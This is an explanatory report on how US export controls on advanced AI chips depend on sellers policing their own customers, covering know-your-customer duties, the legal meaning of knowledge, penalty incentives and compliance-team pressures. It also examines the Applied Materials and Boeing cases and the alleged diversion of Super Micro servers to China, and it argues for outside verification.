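# Self-policing by AI chip sellers under export controls: conflicts of interest in compliance teams and the case for outside verification

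## What are chip sellers required to check, and who checks them?

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries, buyers or uses, or require a government licence for it. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, with China as the main target. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes a long effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, because frontier models have military and economic uses.

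The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on licence applications and penalises companies that break the rules. Its job also has a commercial side. In a press release on the same rule, BIS (2026) says its mission is to advance national security, foreign policy and economic objectives together.

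The seller has to work out whether a sale needs a licence, and if it doesn't, BIS does not approve the sale in advance. "Seller" here means any company that sells chips, whether it designs them, builds them into servers, distributes them or resells them. Each seller has to judge who its buyer is, relying mostly on information from the buyer.

### When a sale needs a licence

Whether a sale needs an export license depends on the chip, its destination, the buyer and what the buyer will do with it. The chip is the easiest of these to check, since sellers know their own products.

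Destination is harder to check because the country rules keep changing. A seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to China, to the other countries under a US arms embargo and to two further groups of countries. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which means the risk that a controlled product will go to a buyer, country or use other than the one declared and permitted. BIS (2026) also loosened the rules in July, when it gave the government of the United Arab Emirates, and approved companies there, licence-free access to advanced chips.

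BIS used to presume that it would refuse license applications for exports to China. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications case by case for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Among other things, the conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to US customers. They also leave part of the policing to the Chinese buyer, which must screen its own users to keep prohibited parties from reaching the chips remotely.

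Sellers must also check the buyer's identity. A company in Tokyo or Frankfurt needs no special treatment unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In that case the seller needs a licence wherever the chips are going. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and, after companies asked whether it still applied, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items*. The order form that gives a seller the delivery address does not show who ultimately owns the company there.

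### From the designer to the data centre

Chips reach their users by several routes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide for policymakers, describes these routes for Nvidia, the leading designer. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy finished servers containing the chips from makers such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. In the longest route, a distributor such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro or Arrow Electronics supplies a reseller, which supplies the customer. The few major distributors rarely deal with end customers, and the resellers are numerous, smaller and scattered around the world.

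Who knows the final buyer depends on how the chips are sold. In a direct sale, the chip designer negotiates with the company that will run the chips. When a server maker sells them, the server maker deals with that company, and the designer knows only what the server maker passes on. If the chips go through a distributor and a reseller, only the reseller necessarily deals with the end customer, and the companies above it may have only a name on a form. Even the reseller may not know who the real user is, because its customer could be a front or could plan to rent out the computing power.

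So the firm that can observe the buyer most closely is often small. If it is also foreign, US authorities will have the most trouble enforcing export rules against it.

### What the seller has to ask

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's inquiry into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives the basic instructions. If nothing suspicious has come to the firm's notice, it may rely on what the customer has told it and repeat that in its own export documents. The firm then has "no affirmative duty" to inquire into, verify or otherwise investigate the customer's account, unless a particular regulation requires it.

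What creates the duty is a red flag, a sign in the transaction that diversion may be coming. BIS gives 29 examples and says that the list is incomplete. Many would make any salesperson pause:

- The customer will not say what the product is for, or does not seem to know what it does.
- It has little or no business history, or offers cash for something that buyers normally finance.
- It turns down routine installation or training.
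- The final delivery address belongs to a freight company.

Other red flags take some research to spot. One is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that face special licence requirements. Another is uncertainty about who will ultimately own or use the goods, and BIS names advanced computing items among the goods for which a seller would typically have this information. A server maker that receives a large order from a distributor, with no end customer named, therefore needs to resolve that uncertainty before it ships.

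The last example on the list would require the most of sellers. A seller that knows a foreign party to the deal has an owner on the Entity List would have to find out how large that owner's share is, or get a licence if it cannot. BIS has suspended the rule that contains this requirement, most recently until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

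Once a red flag appears, the seller has to inquire and then review all the information again. If the answers explain the flag, the sale may go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for instance as a licence application. The seller itself decides whether there is a flag, whether the explanation is good enough, and whether it needs to tell BIS.

Since the duty depends on information reaching the firm, a firm could try to avoid it by keeping information out. BIS calls this self-blinding and warns against it, giving the example of a company that instructs its sales force to tell customers not to discuss where the product is really going. Such a policy does not protect the company from liability and usually counts against it in an enforcement case. Management cannot use its own ignorance as a defense either, because BIS can treat what one employee knows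 as known to the firm. A company with no procedure for passing such knowledge to senior staff may also be self-blinding.

### What counts as knowing

Much of what sellers must check depends on how BIS defines knowledge in the EAR. The definition covers both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators may infer that awareness from "the conscious disregard of facts known to a person" or from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

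A seller can therefore "know" of a smuggling plan without having proof of it. A sales manager who ships to a customer they think is very probably a front has knowledge. A manager who stops reading the emails because of what they might contain probably does too.

The definition is less clear about a seller that was merely careless. It treats "reason to know" as a synonym for "knowledge", which sounds like a test of what a sensible person would have noticed. But the wording that follows is about awareness, and a compliance officer who honestly missed the signs was not aware of them. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing the phrase "high probability", but the text in force in August 2026 still had the old wording. Under that wording, a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts is in trouble, while one that runs a quick, shallow check in good faith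 and finds nothing is much safer.

### Who is liable, and for what

Some violations do not require knowledge or intent. The first prohibition in BIS's *Part 764*, for example, covers any transaction contrary to the regulations. A company that sends a controlled chip to China without the necessary licence has broken the rule even if the cause was a clerical error, and BIS can fine it or take away its right to export. The company's state of mind may affect whether BIS seeks a penalty and how heavy it is, but it is not a defence.

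A separate rule prohibits people from selling, transporting, financing or servicing an item only if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. Criminal liability further requires that the person acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

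These distinctions determine who is liable after a resale. Suppose Nvidia lawfully sells chips to a server maker, the servers pass to a reseller, and the reseller sends them to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server maker are not responsible for the onward sale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. A company is liable without fault only for its own shipments. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign, because the EAR still apply to the chips abroad. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm by its own decision, but to put someone in prison, the Justice Department has to bring an indictment and secure an arrest, often by extradition.

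After the sale, a designer is still liable for false statements in its own filings and for red flags that it saw and ignored. If a customer asks for service on a machine that probably never had the licence it needed, BIS treats the request as a new red flag, and the designer must resolve it before helping.

A buyer concealing a Chinese parent company differs from a buyer reselling chips because it means the seller's own shipment lacked a required licence. As the rule is worded, even an honest seller who was deceived has committed a civil violation. Sellers therefore have a reason to check ownership even when no red flag obliges them to.

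BIS also encourages companies to report their own violations. Disclosure reduces the likely penalty, and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation increases it. A disclosure counts as the company's only if senior management has authorised it. If management refuses, a compliance officer can still write to BIS as an individual, as the regulations invite anyone who learns of a violation to do, but the company gets no credit.

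### One order, step by step

In a hypothetical but ordinary order, a young cloud company in Osaka asks a Japanese reseller for a hundred servers with Nvidia chips. The reseller orders them from a distributor, which orders them from a server maker in California. Japan is not in any of the country groups that require a licence, so if the cloud company is what it appears to be, the sale doesn't need approval from BIS.

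| Step | Who checks | Who pays that person | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the order | Reseller's sales staff | The reseller | The customer's representatives, its purchase order, its stated use |
| Screening the customer | Compliance teams of the distributor and the server maker | The companies making the sale | Names and addresses, an end-use statement, government lists, company registers, the customer's website |
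| Deciding whether a licence is needed | Server maker's export staff | The server maker | The chip's classification, the declared destination, the declared parent company |
| Filing the export record | Server maker or its freight forwarder | The server maker, or the foreign buyer if the buyer appointed the forwarder | The invoice, the quantities, the named recipient |
| Leaving the country | US customs and BIS officers | The US government | The electronic filing, and the boxes if they open them |
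| Delivery | The carrier and the receiving warehouse | Whoever bought the freight; the recipient | The bill of lading (the carrier's record of the cargo), box counts, perhaps serial numbers |
| After installation | Nobody, unless BIS chooses the site or a special condition applies | The US government, if BIS goes | The machines |

In every row before the last, almost everyone relies on paperwork, and much of it repeats what the customer said at the start. The end-use statement is the clearest example. In *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub*, written for compliance professionals, Carlson and Huneke, a consultant and a lawyer, point out that such certificates are essentially self-representations, and that people planning to evade the controls will not admit it on a form. The distributor's copy, the server maker's copy and the government filing may all agree because they repeat the same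 false statement.

Company registers and commercial databases are better evidence because the customer did not write them for the seller's check. They can show that a firm has a parent company, shares a director with another firm or is only three weeks old, but not where a server is. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low for effectiveness, thorough KYC checks medium and physical inspection high. These are their judgements rather than measurements, but the order seems right because filling a hall with working servers costs much more than forging an invoice.

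BIS, customs and the Census Bureau can all search the export filings, so BIS can notice when an unknown firm suddenly becomes a large importer, which no single seller could see. However, the filings are confidential, and they record what left the United States but not what is at a given site today. Current record-keeping rules don't require ordinary buyers to maintain an inventory log that an inspector could compare with the chips on site.

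Nvidia does not appear in the table, and its customer in this order is the server maker. Nvidia may choose to check buyers further down the chain, but BIS's guidance does not require this if Nvidia is not aware of any red flags.

If the Osaka company had a parent in Shenzhen, the sale would need a licence, and BIS officials would examine it before anything shipped. But they would start from an application that the seller wrote, largely with information from the customer, and they would see it only if someone in the chain had found the parent. If instead the ownership stayed the same, but the customer declined installation and asked for delivery to a freight company's warehouse, the server maker would have to inquire. If its compliance team accepted the explanation, the company could ship the servers without having to tell anyone outside that a question had come up.

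### Three kinds of checker

Avellar and Grunewald write that the exporting company, BIS, or a private auditor accredited by BIS could carry out such checks. These options differ in who pays the checker and who receives the results.

Most of the table describes self-policing, in which a seller's employees examine the customer and report their findings to their own management. These employees see many orders, early and in commercial detail, and can stop a shipment the same day, but the company that pays them also wants to make the sale.

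In a government inspection, officials visit the buyer to confirm that it is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. BIS calls this an end-use check and can do one before or after shipment. The inspectors have legal powers and no stake in the sale, but there are few of them relative to the number of chips, and abroad they generally depend on the host country's cooperation.

Under a system of independent audits, a private export auditor from outside the seller would look for diversion, following standards that BIS sets. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. The closest thing in the current chip rules is the third-party testing that BIS requires for H200-class exports to China, but this checks the product and doesn't assess the buyer's honesty.

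The chip industry often uses "audit" loosely to mean a seller's review of its own distributors. Carlson and Huneke cite a 2024 US Senate investigation into how American semiconductors had ended up in Russian weapons, which criticised chip companies for doing too few of these reviews. An audit official at one company told the investigators that the reviews were "not difficult" and "scripted". The investigation did not concern AI chips, but AI chip sellers audit their distributors in the same way. Even a thorough audit of this kind is self-policing, because the seller chooses the questions, pays for the review and decides what to do about the findings.

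## Why might a seller's compliance team let a doubtful sale through?

A seller's compliance team, the employees who screen orders, may approve an order it has doubts about because the company wants the revenue, or because the employee who would have to refuse has more to lose by refusing than by approving. Customers also sometimes deceive the team.

### The firm's calculation

The maximum civil penalty is a rough measure of what a company risks. For each violation, it is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of $374,474 (eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations), whichever is higher. The fixed sum usually rises with inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left a gap in the price data (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). The fixed sum rarely matters for AI hardware,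 because twice the transaction value is higher for any sale above about $187,000. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one order in which the servers averaged about $227,000 each.

Suppose an order is worth V and shipping it earns the seller a profit of mV, where m is the profit margin. If p is the chance that BIS later imposes the maximum penalty of 2V, the expected penalty is 2pV. The sale breaks even when mV = 2pV, or p = m/2.

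At a 10% margin, which is plausible for a company that builds servers around other firms' chips, the break-even chance is 5%. At a 70% margin, closer to what a leading chip designer earns, it is 35%. That second seller could pay the maximum fine on one such sale in three and still come out slightly ahead. The size of the fine matters as much as the margin:

| Fine if BIS penalises the sale | Break-even chance at a 10% margin | Break-even chance at a 70% margin |
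|---|---|---|
| Half the order's value | 20% | None: the fine is smaller than the profit |
| The order's value | 10% | 70% |
| Twice the order's value (current maximum) | 5% | 35% |
| Four times the order's value | 2.5% | 17.5% |

The chance p is the product of several chances. The buyer has to be a front, and BIS has to find out. If the offence is the buyer's later resale, BIS also has to show that the seller knew. If a manager puts these chances at 50%, 20% and 50%, p is 5%. A company with a 10% margin would then expect to break even on an order that its own manager thinks is as likely as not to be fraudulent, and a company with a 70% margin would expect to come out far ahead.

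David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that current fines are too low to deter violators or "create a culture of compliance in companies". His testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), also asked for more money for the agency, but the arithmetic supports his complaint about fines. A bill in Congress would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the transaction and the fixed sum to $1.2 million, according to a press release from its sponsor's office, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). For large server orders, only the multiple matters, and doubling it would halve the break-even chance. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 44–0 in April (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and senators introduced a bill with the same purpose in June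 (*To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2026).

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A bad sale is riskier than these figures show. A wilful violation is a crime, and a larger profit doesn't make up for a manager going to prison. BIS can also charge more than one violation over the same exports. Export Law Blog describes a case against Amplifier Research in which BIS added a separate count of "acting with knowledge" of the illegal exports. Each count has its own maximum penalty, so the total can exceed twice the order's value.

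The largest threat is probably a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in US exports. A firm that sells mostly abroad might not survive one. Losing Nvidia's chips could be just as bad for a server maker, because it would lose its legitimate AI business along with the doubtful order. Nvidia told Gerut that its partners must be committed to strict compliance.

Shortages can also reduce the incentive to approve a doubtful sale. If a seller has more buyers than chips, refusing one customer costs it little, because another will buy the same servers at a similar price. The m in the formula is then close to zero. It rises again if the doubtful buyer offers a premium, as a smuggler can afford to, or if demand weakens and the servers go unsold.

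The formula also omits factors that make a bad sale more attractive. BIS often has reason to settle for less than the maximum fine, for instance when a company reports itself. The fine also comes long after the sale, and if a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a fine four years away is worth only about two thirds of its face value today. Finally, the formula treats each order as an isolated sale, although a seller that refuses a big customer may lose its business for good.

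### A sale that the compliance staff approved

That last consideration was prominent at Applied Materials, a large American maker of chip-making equipment. The case does not involve AI chips or a customer with a false identity, but it documents both commercial pressure and a compliance team's reasoning. The company has admitted the conduct described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*.

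In September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to send certain goods to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and in December it put SMIC on the Entity List. SMIC had bought about $1.4 billion of tools from Applied Materials since 2016. Losing SMIC's orders for ion implanters, machines used in making chips, would have cost Applied Materials $112–150 million a year in revenue, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion a year. In January 2021 a managing director wrote that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door".

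Applied Materials did apply for licences, but while it waited, it moved part of the implanters' assembly and testing to South Korea and shipped the machines to SMIC from there. Its trade compliance staff had concluded that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the machines into foreign products outside the EAR. That test comes from customs law and does not appear in the EAR. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block whenever a machine met the conditions on an internal checklist. The company made 54 illegal shipments this way and attempted two more.

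BIS describes the legal conclusion as a mistake and does not accuse the compliance staff of bad faith in its order. The staff were experienced, since the company had applied for more than 1,100 licences. But the mistake permitted the sales that senior executives most wanted. Staff who had reached the opposite conclusion would have had to defend it against people who were losing a major customer, while the conclusion that allowed the sales probably met less resistance. We cannot tell from the order how much this pressure affected the analysis.

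The penalty was $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of the goods. It equaled about two years of the implanter revenue at stake, but only about 1% of the company's 2022 revenue. BIS imposed it in February 2026, more than three years after the last shipment. BIS also ordered a three-year denial of export privileges but suspended it on condition that the company pays the penalty and completes two audits. About 90% of the company's revenue came from abroad, so an active denial would have hurt it far more than the fine. But a denial would also have damaged an important American manufacturer, so a large seller may reasonably doubt that BIS would go that far.

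### When asking is riskier than not asking

The EAR's definition of knowledge can also discourage a firm from investigating a doubtful buyer. If a compliance officer investigates and clears the buyer, the company has spent some time and makes the sale. If the officer finds proof of fraud, the company loses the sale. Often, though, the inquiry turns up something inconclusive, such as a director who shares a name with someone at a blacklisted firm, or a data centre too small for the order, and the file now contains a written red flag. If the company ships anyway and the servers end up in China, investigators can use that file to show that it knew.

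In the earlier example, the manager estimated a 50% chance that BIS could prove knowledge. If a memo in the file raises that to nearly 100%, the overall chance of a penalty roughly doubles, from 5% to nearly 10%. So an inquiry benefits the company only if it is willing to act on the answer, and a company that intends to ship regardless is better off with little on file.

The law tries to close this gap by treating wilful avoidance of facts as knowledge. But an investigator has to show that someone avoided the facts on purpose, and a questionnaire that omits floor plans and electricity contracts looks much the same whether the omission was careless or deliberate. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a stricter "reasonable person" standard, along with a safe harbour from liability based on knowledge. Depending on its terms, a safe harbour can reward a company for asking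 questions. BIS withdrew the whole proposal after public comment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006).

Whether a seller can safely stay ignorant depends partly on how aggressively prosecutors enforce the law. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law-school blog, American anti-bribery law has used the same "high probability" wording since 1988, and this wording drives enforcement against companies whose agents pay bribes for them. Companies subject to that law learned to investigate their agents, and the same wording could in principle lead chip sellers to investigate their resellers.

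Dividing information between departments is a weaker defence than it may appear. Carlson and Huneke note that US law generally adds together what a company's employees know, under the collective knowledge doctrine. If a salesperson has heard that the customer's engineers are in Shenzhen and a shipping clerk has noticed the freight company's address, the law may treat the company as knowing both facts even though no individual does. Export Law Blog observes that the EAR's definition of knowledge does not specify when a company, as opposed to an employee, knows something, so a company has some room to contest the point.

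Knowledge matters most for liability over a reseller's conduct, so the incentive not to ask is strongest for companies further up the chain.

### The employee who has to refuse

A company could have good reason to refuse a doubtful order and still ship it, because the employee who decides has different interests from the company's. When a compliance officer holds up a large order, the salesperson misses a target, the customer complains and that quarter's revenue falls. If the officer was right, usually nobody finds out, because the servers never shipped. If the officer approves an order that turns out to violate export controls, the fine may come years later, and shareholders pay it.

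Much of the pressure comes from ordinary company structure. The executive who wants the order released may be several grades above the compliance officer. If the compliance department reports to the head of sales or operations, the officer may be refusing the person who decides their pay and promotion. Even if the officer doesn't earn a sales bonus, colleagues who do can keep offering new explanations for the same red flag until the officer accepts one.

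Deadlines also limit which checks are possible. An officer can search a company register in an afternoon, but arranging a visit to a data centre in another country can take weeks. If the order has to ship before the quarter ends, the officer will probably do the register search, even though a front company can pass it much more easily than a site visit.

During a visit, the customer provides access, chooses the route through the building and often arranges the car, the interpreter and dinner. An employee who has just accepted this hospitality may find it awkward to ask for a serial number or open a locked room. Carlson and Huneke advise companies to ask what "incentives or pressures" affect the people who supply evidence for an audit, and the same question applies to the employee who collects it.

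The fear of losing one's job underlies all this. A manager does not need to threaten staff who remember that the last colleague to block a major deal lost their job. An officer might convince themselves that the customer's explanation is adequate and approve the order without anyone telling them to break the law.

### What happened to Boeing's in-house certifiers

There seems to be no survey of how often compliance staff at chip sellers face such pressure. The closest well-documented comparison is the aircraft industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, delegates some certification work to Boeing employees. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests when they decide whether an aircraft meets the rules.

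Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, while it was certifying the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* published the main figures. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed that they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it in more than one situation. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, schedule pressure and the "dual role" of working for the company and the regulator.

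Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of employees in the survey understood how to report undue pressure. Boeing's chief engineer told the House Transportation Committee that the company regularly trained managers on how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it. But knowing how to report pressure helps only if employees can do so safely. In 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers had harassed inspection staff to work faster, threatened to replace them, and refused a promotion interview to a manager who had reported undue pressure, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020).

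The problem persisted after the crashes and the reforms that followed. In 2021 a government inspector general concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not make the delegated staff "adequately independent" (Ars Technica, *Boeing faces $3.1M fine for door plug blowout, hundreds of safety violations*). The FAA (2025) later found that a Boeing employee from outside the delegated unit had pressured a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply. In a wider survey of about 2,100 Boeing workers in May 2024, fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not caused their team to lower its standards (Gulf News, *May survey results were released in a memo ahead of a hearing*).

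The 2016 figures measure what employees perceived, but they do not show how many gave in. People who had felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. Even so, 39% is high for a group with a formal duty to a regulator and a procedure for reporting interference. Compliance staff at a chip seller have no such duty to BIS. Boeing also has a stronger commercial reason to listen to its inspectors, because a defective aircraft may kill its customers' passengers, while a diverted server still works for whoever receives it. However, every aircraft must be certified before delivery, so any inspector could delay one, whereas most chip orders raise no suspicion and give nobody a reason to pressure compliance staff.

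### Why rely on sellers at all?

Sellers see orders early enough to stop them, and they also have information that an outsider would struggle to reproduce. An engineer who configures AI servers can tell when a customer's cooling plans do not match its order, and a sales team that has worked in a country for ten years knows which firms there could plausibly finance a data centre.

In one alleged plot, a seller's checks worked. US authorities accuse three men of conspiring to smuggle Nvidia chips to China by presenting companies in Thailand as the buyers. According to the allegations that Gerut reports, one of them ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for China. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the order. The group then tried to buy another 500 servers, but that deal also failed.

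If the allegations are true, a compliance team gave up a $170 million sale. Such successes are easy to overlook because a refused order seldom leads to a court case, while a failed check may lead to an indictment. Public cases therefore leave out most refused orders, which makes self-policing look worse than it is. They also leave out undiscovered diversions, which makes it look better, and no one can say which group is larger.

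A seller that refuses a doubtful sale may also lose the revenue to a less careful competitor without keeping any chips out of China, because the buyer can go elsewhere. Greg Thomas, whose firm tracks grey-market chip sales, told Gerut that the industry's compliance culture has not kept up with the incentive to smuggle: "The money is just too good." His firm's business is supply-chain surveillance, so he has an interest in saying this, but the refused buyers' second attempt is consistent with his claim.

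The penalties for failure are at least rising. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over illegal transfers of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026, by Gerut's count. The government has also slowed its training and outreach, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Larger fines and less official help in avoiding them give companies a reason to spend more on compliance. That incentive will be stronger for large companies with reputations to protect than for a small reseller that can close and reopen under another name.

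### Can a company protect its own checkers?

The usual remedies each deal with part of the problem: moving the compliance team out of the sales hierarchy, letting it block sales, and giving it direct access to the board.

A separate reporting line stops the head of sales from deciding the compliance officer's pay, and it is probably the most cost-effective of these changes. But the officer still works for a company that profits from the sale, and colleagues with no authority over the officer can still apply pressure. In the case the FAA described in 2025, the pressure came from an employee outside the delegated unit.

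A veto is stronger, because silence or delay then stops the shipment, but its value depends on who can lift it. Applied Materials had an automatic block on shipments to SMIC, which failed because the company's own staff could release each machine under a rule they had misread. Requiring a second signature from someone outside the business, such as an independent lawyer, might have exposed the error. The company would need to apply that requirement especially to its most valuable orders, because executives will most want exceptions for those.

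A compliance team's access to the board helps when directors do not know what their managers are doing. Carlson and Huneke argue that directors have a personal reason to listen, because recent court cases treat oversight as part of their duty of loyalty, and the usual protections from liability may not cover a breach of that duty. Compliance teams can use this argument when they ask for staff and money.

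Access to the board may not be enough to stop a doubtful sale. At Boeing, Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme, the general counsel, the chief executive and the board that the pace of production was endangering safety. The House Transportation Committee found that none of them responded adequately, though it had no evidence that the production problems he identified caused either crash. Access to the board helps even less if a director is behind the sale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who had served on its board, with running a scheme to smuggle servers. He has pleaded not guilty.

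All three safeguards leave the company free to decide what happens to an unwelcome finding. BIS limited that freedom in its settlement with Applied Materials, which will carry out the two audits itself but must send BIS the results, along with the export records for any violation they identify. The company's own employees will still have to find the problems, but if management withholds a written finding, it risks BIS activating the suspended denial order.

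## What happened inside Super Micro's compliance checks?

The compliance team at Super Micro Computer (also written Supermicro), a Californian server maker, grew suspicious of a large customer, held its shipments and audited it. US prosecutors allege that the customer was a front for buyers in China and that a Super Micro co-founder directed its orders. They say the customer bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers despite these checks.

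Much of this is still allegation. Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 but have not charged the company. One of the men has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one has never appeared in court.

### The defendants and their customer

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw founded Super Micro in 1993 with Charles Liang and Liang's wife, Sara Liu. Liang is still chief executive and chairman. Liaw left after an accounting scandal in 2018, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). He was also senior vice president of business development, so his job was to bring in sales. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

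*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified in the indictment only as "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export the servers to China.

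The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, though news reports often give it as the amount diverted. Prosecutors allege that "billions of dollars' worth" went to China, but they give a specific figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went there.

Company-1 had become important to Super Micro well before that. In the last quarter of the 2024 fiscal year, it was the eleventh most profitable customer worldwide and brought in about $99.7 million, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, which quotes the indictment. Purchases of $2.5 billion over two years average more than $300 million a quarter, so its orders must have grown greatly afterwards. This was a success for the sales side, but a little-known firm buying at that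 rate raises an obvious question for a compliance team about where it will install the equipment.

### The holds

As Company-1's purchases increased, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. A hold was the team's strongest tool because it works while the servers are still in the seller's hands and requires no proof of fraud. It could have given the team enough time to establish whether Company-1 had a data centre that could run the servers it was ordering.

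The compliance team got much of its information from the customer and the managers who handled the account. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted messaging to share draft answers containing false information about Company-1's sales and operations. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. A lease supplied by the customer is weak evidence unless someone confirms it with the landlord or visits the building.

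Prosecutors also accuse Liaw and Chang of trying to get the holds removed. The indictment, as quoted by CRN, says that the defendants "pressured certain of the U.S. Manufacturer's compliance team members" to authorise shipments. Prosecutors say they knew the servers would go to China. One of the people accused of applying this pressure was a founder of the company and a member of its board, which would make the contest described in the previous section very unequal.

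These allegations don't imply that the staff who released the shipments knew where the servers were going. If they had known, the defendants would have had little use for false leases. More likely, an employee who wanted to stop resisting a director could rely on documents in the file that made approval look reasonable. A compliance officer with doubts about a buyer would normally ask the colleagues who know the account, but here those colleagues were allegedly running the scheme.

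### Two reviews in 2024

In late 2024 the compliance team began an audit of Company-1 that could have established whether the servers Super Micro had already delivered were still where the customer said they were. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Super Micro employee, to do the inspection, and worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditor's access. "Friendly" may have meant only that the auditor would not push hard, not that the auditor was in on the plan. Either way, if prosecutors are right, a manager with an interest in the sale influenced who would check it.

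Super Micro's financial auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), resigned in October 2024 in the middle of an audit and wrote that it could no longer rely on the company's management. The board brought in a new director, Susie Giordano, to lead an independent review with the law firm Cooley and a forensic firm. According to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, the export part of the review examined whether eleven transactions that EY had noted complied with US law at the time. Giordano reported finding no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round the controls or knew that products might be diverted, and the review judged the compliance programme reasonable.

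On the prosecutors' timeline, the scheme was already running at the time of the review. The review could still have been honest and careful. The reviewers could have exposed Company-1 only if some of its orders were among the eleven transactions they examined. Even then, a shipment to a Southeast Asian buyer could look lawful when it left, because the alleged diversion came afterwards. To find the diversion, the reviewers would have had to trace the machines to where they were running. But readers could easily take the review's conclusion as a verdict on Super Micro's exports in general, when it rested on a small set of transactions that a financial auditor had picked.

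There had also been a public warning in 2024, when Reuters reported that China had acquired banned Nvidia chips in servers from Super Micro and other makers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis recall that report in their Reuters story on the indictment.

### The rush in spring 2025

In January 2025 the US government announced further restrictions on AI exports, due to start on 13 May. According to the indictment, Liaw texted an executive at Company-1 that they needed to speed up the orders before then. A few days later he offered to ship 512 units with Nvidia's B200 chip by February and wrote, "Let us run fast before May 13!" The $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in the weeks before and after that deadline.

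Hurrying to buy before a rule changes is legal, and honest customers do it too, so the compliance team could not have treated the rush as proof of wrongdoing. The incriminating evidence was in private messages, which investigators can obtain by legal process but a compliance team generally cannot see. In March the Company-1 executive sent Liaw a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Prosecutors say Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders.

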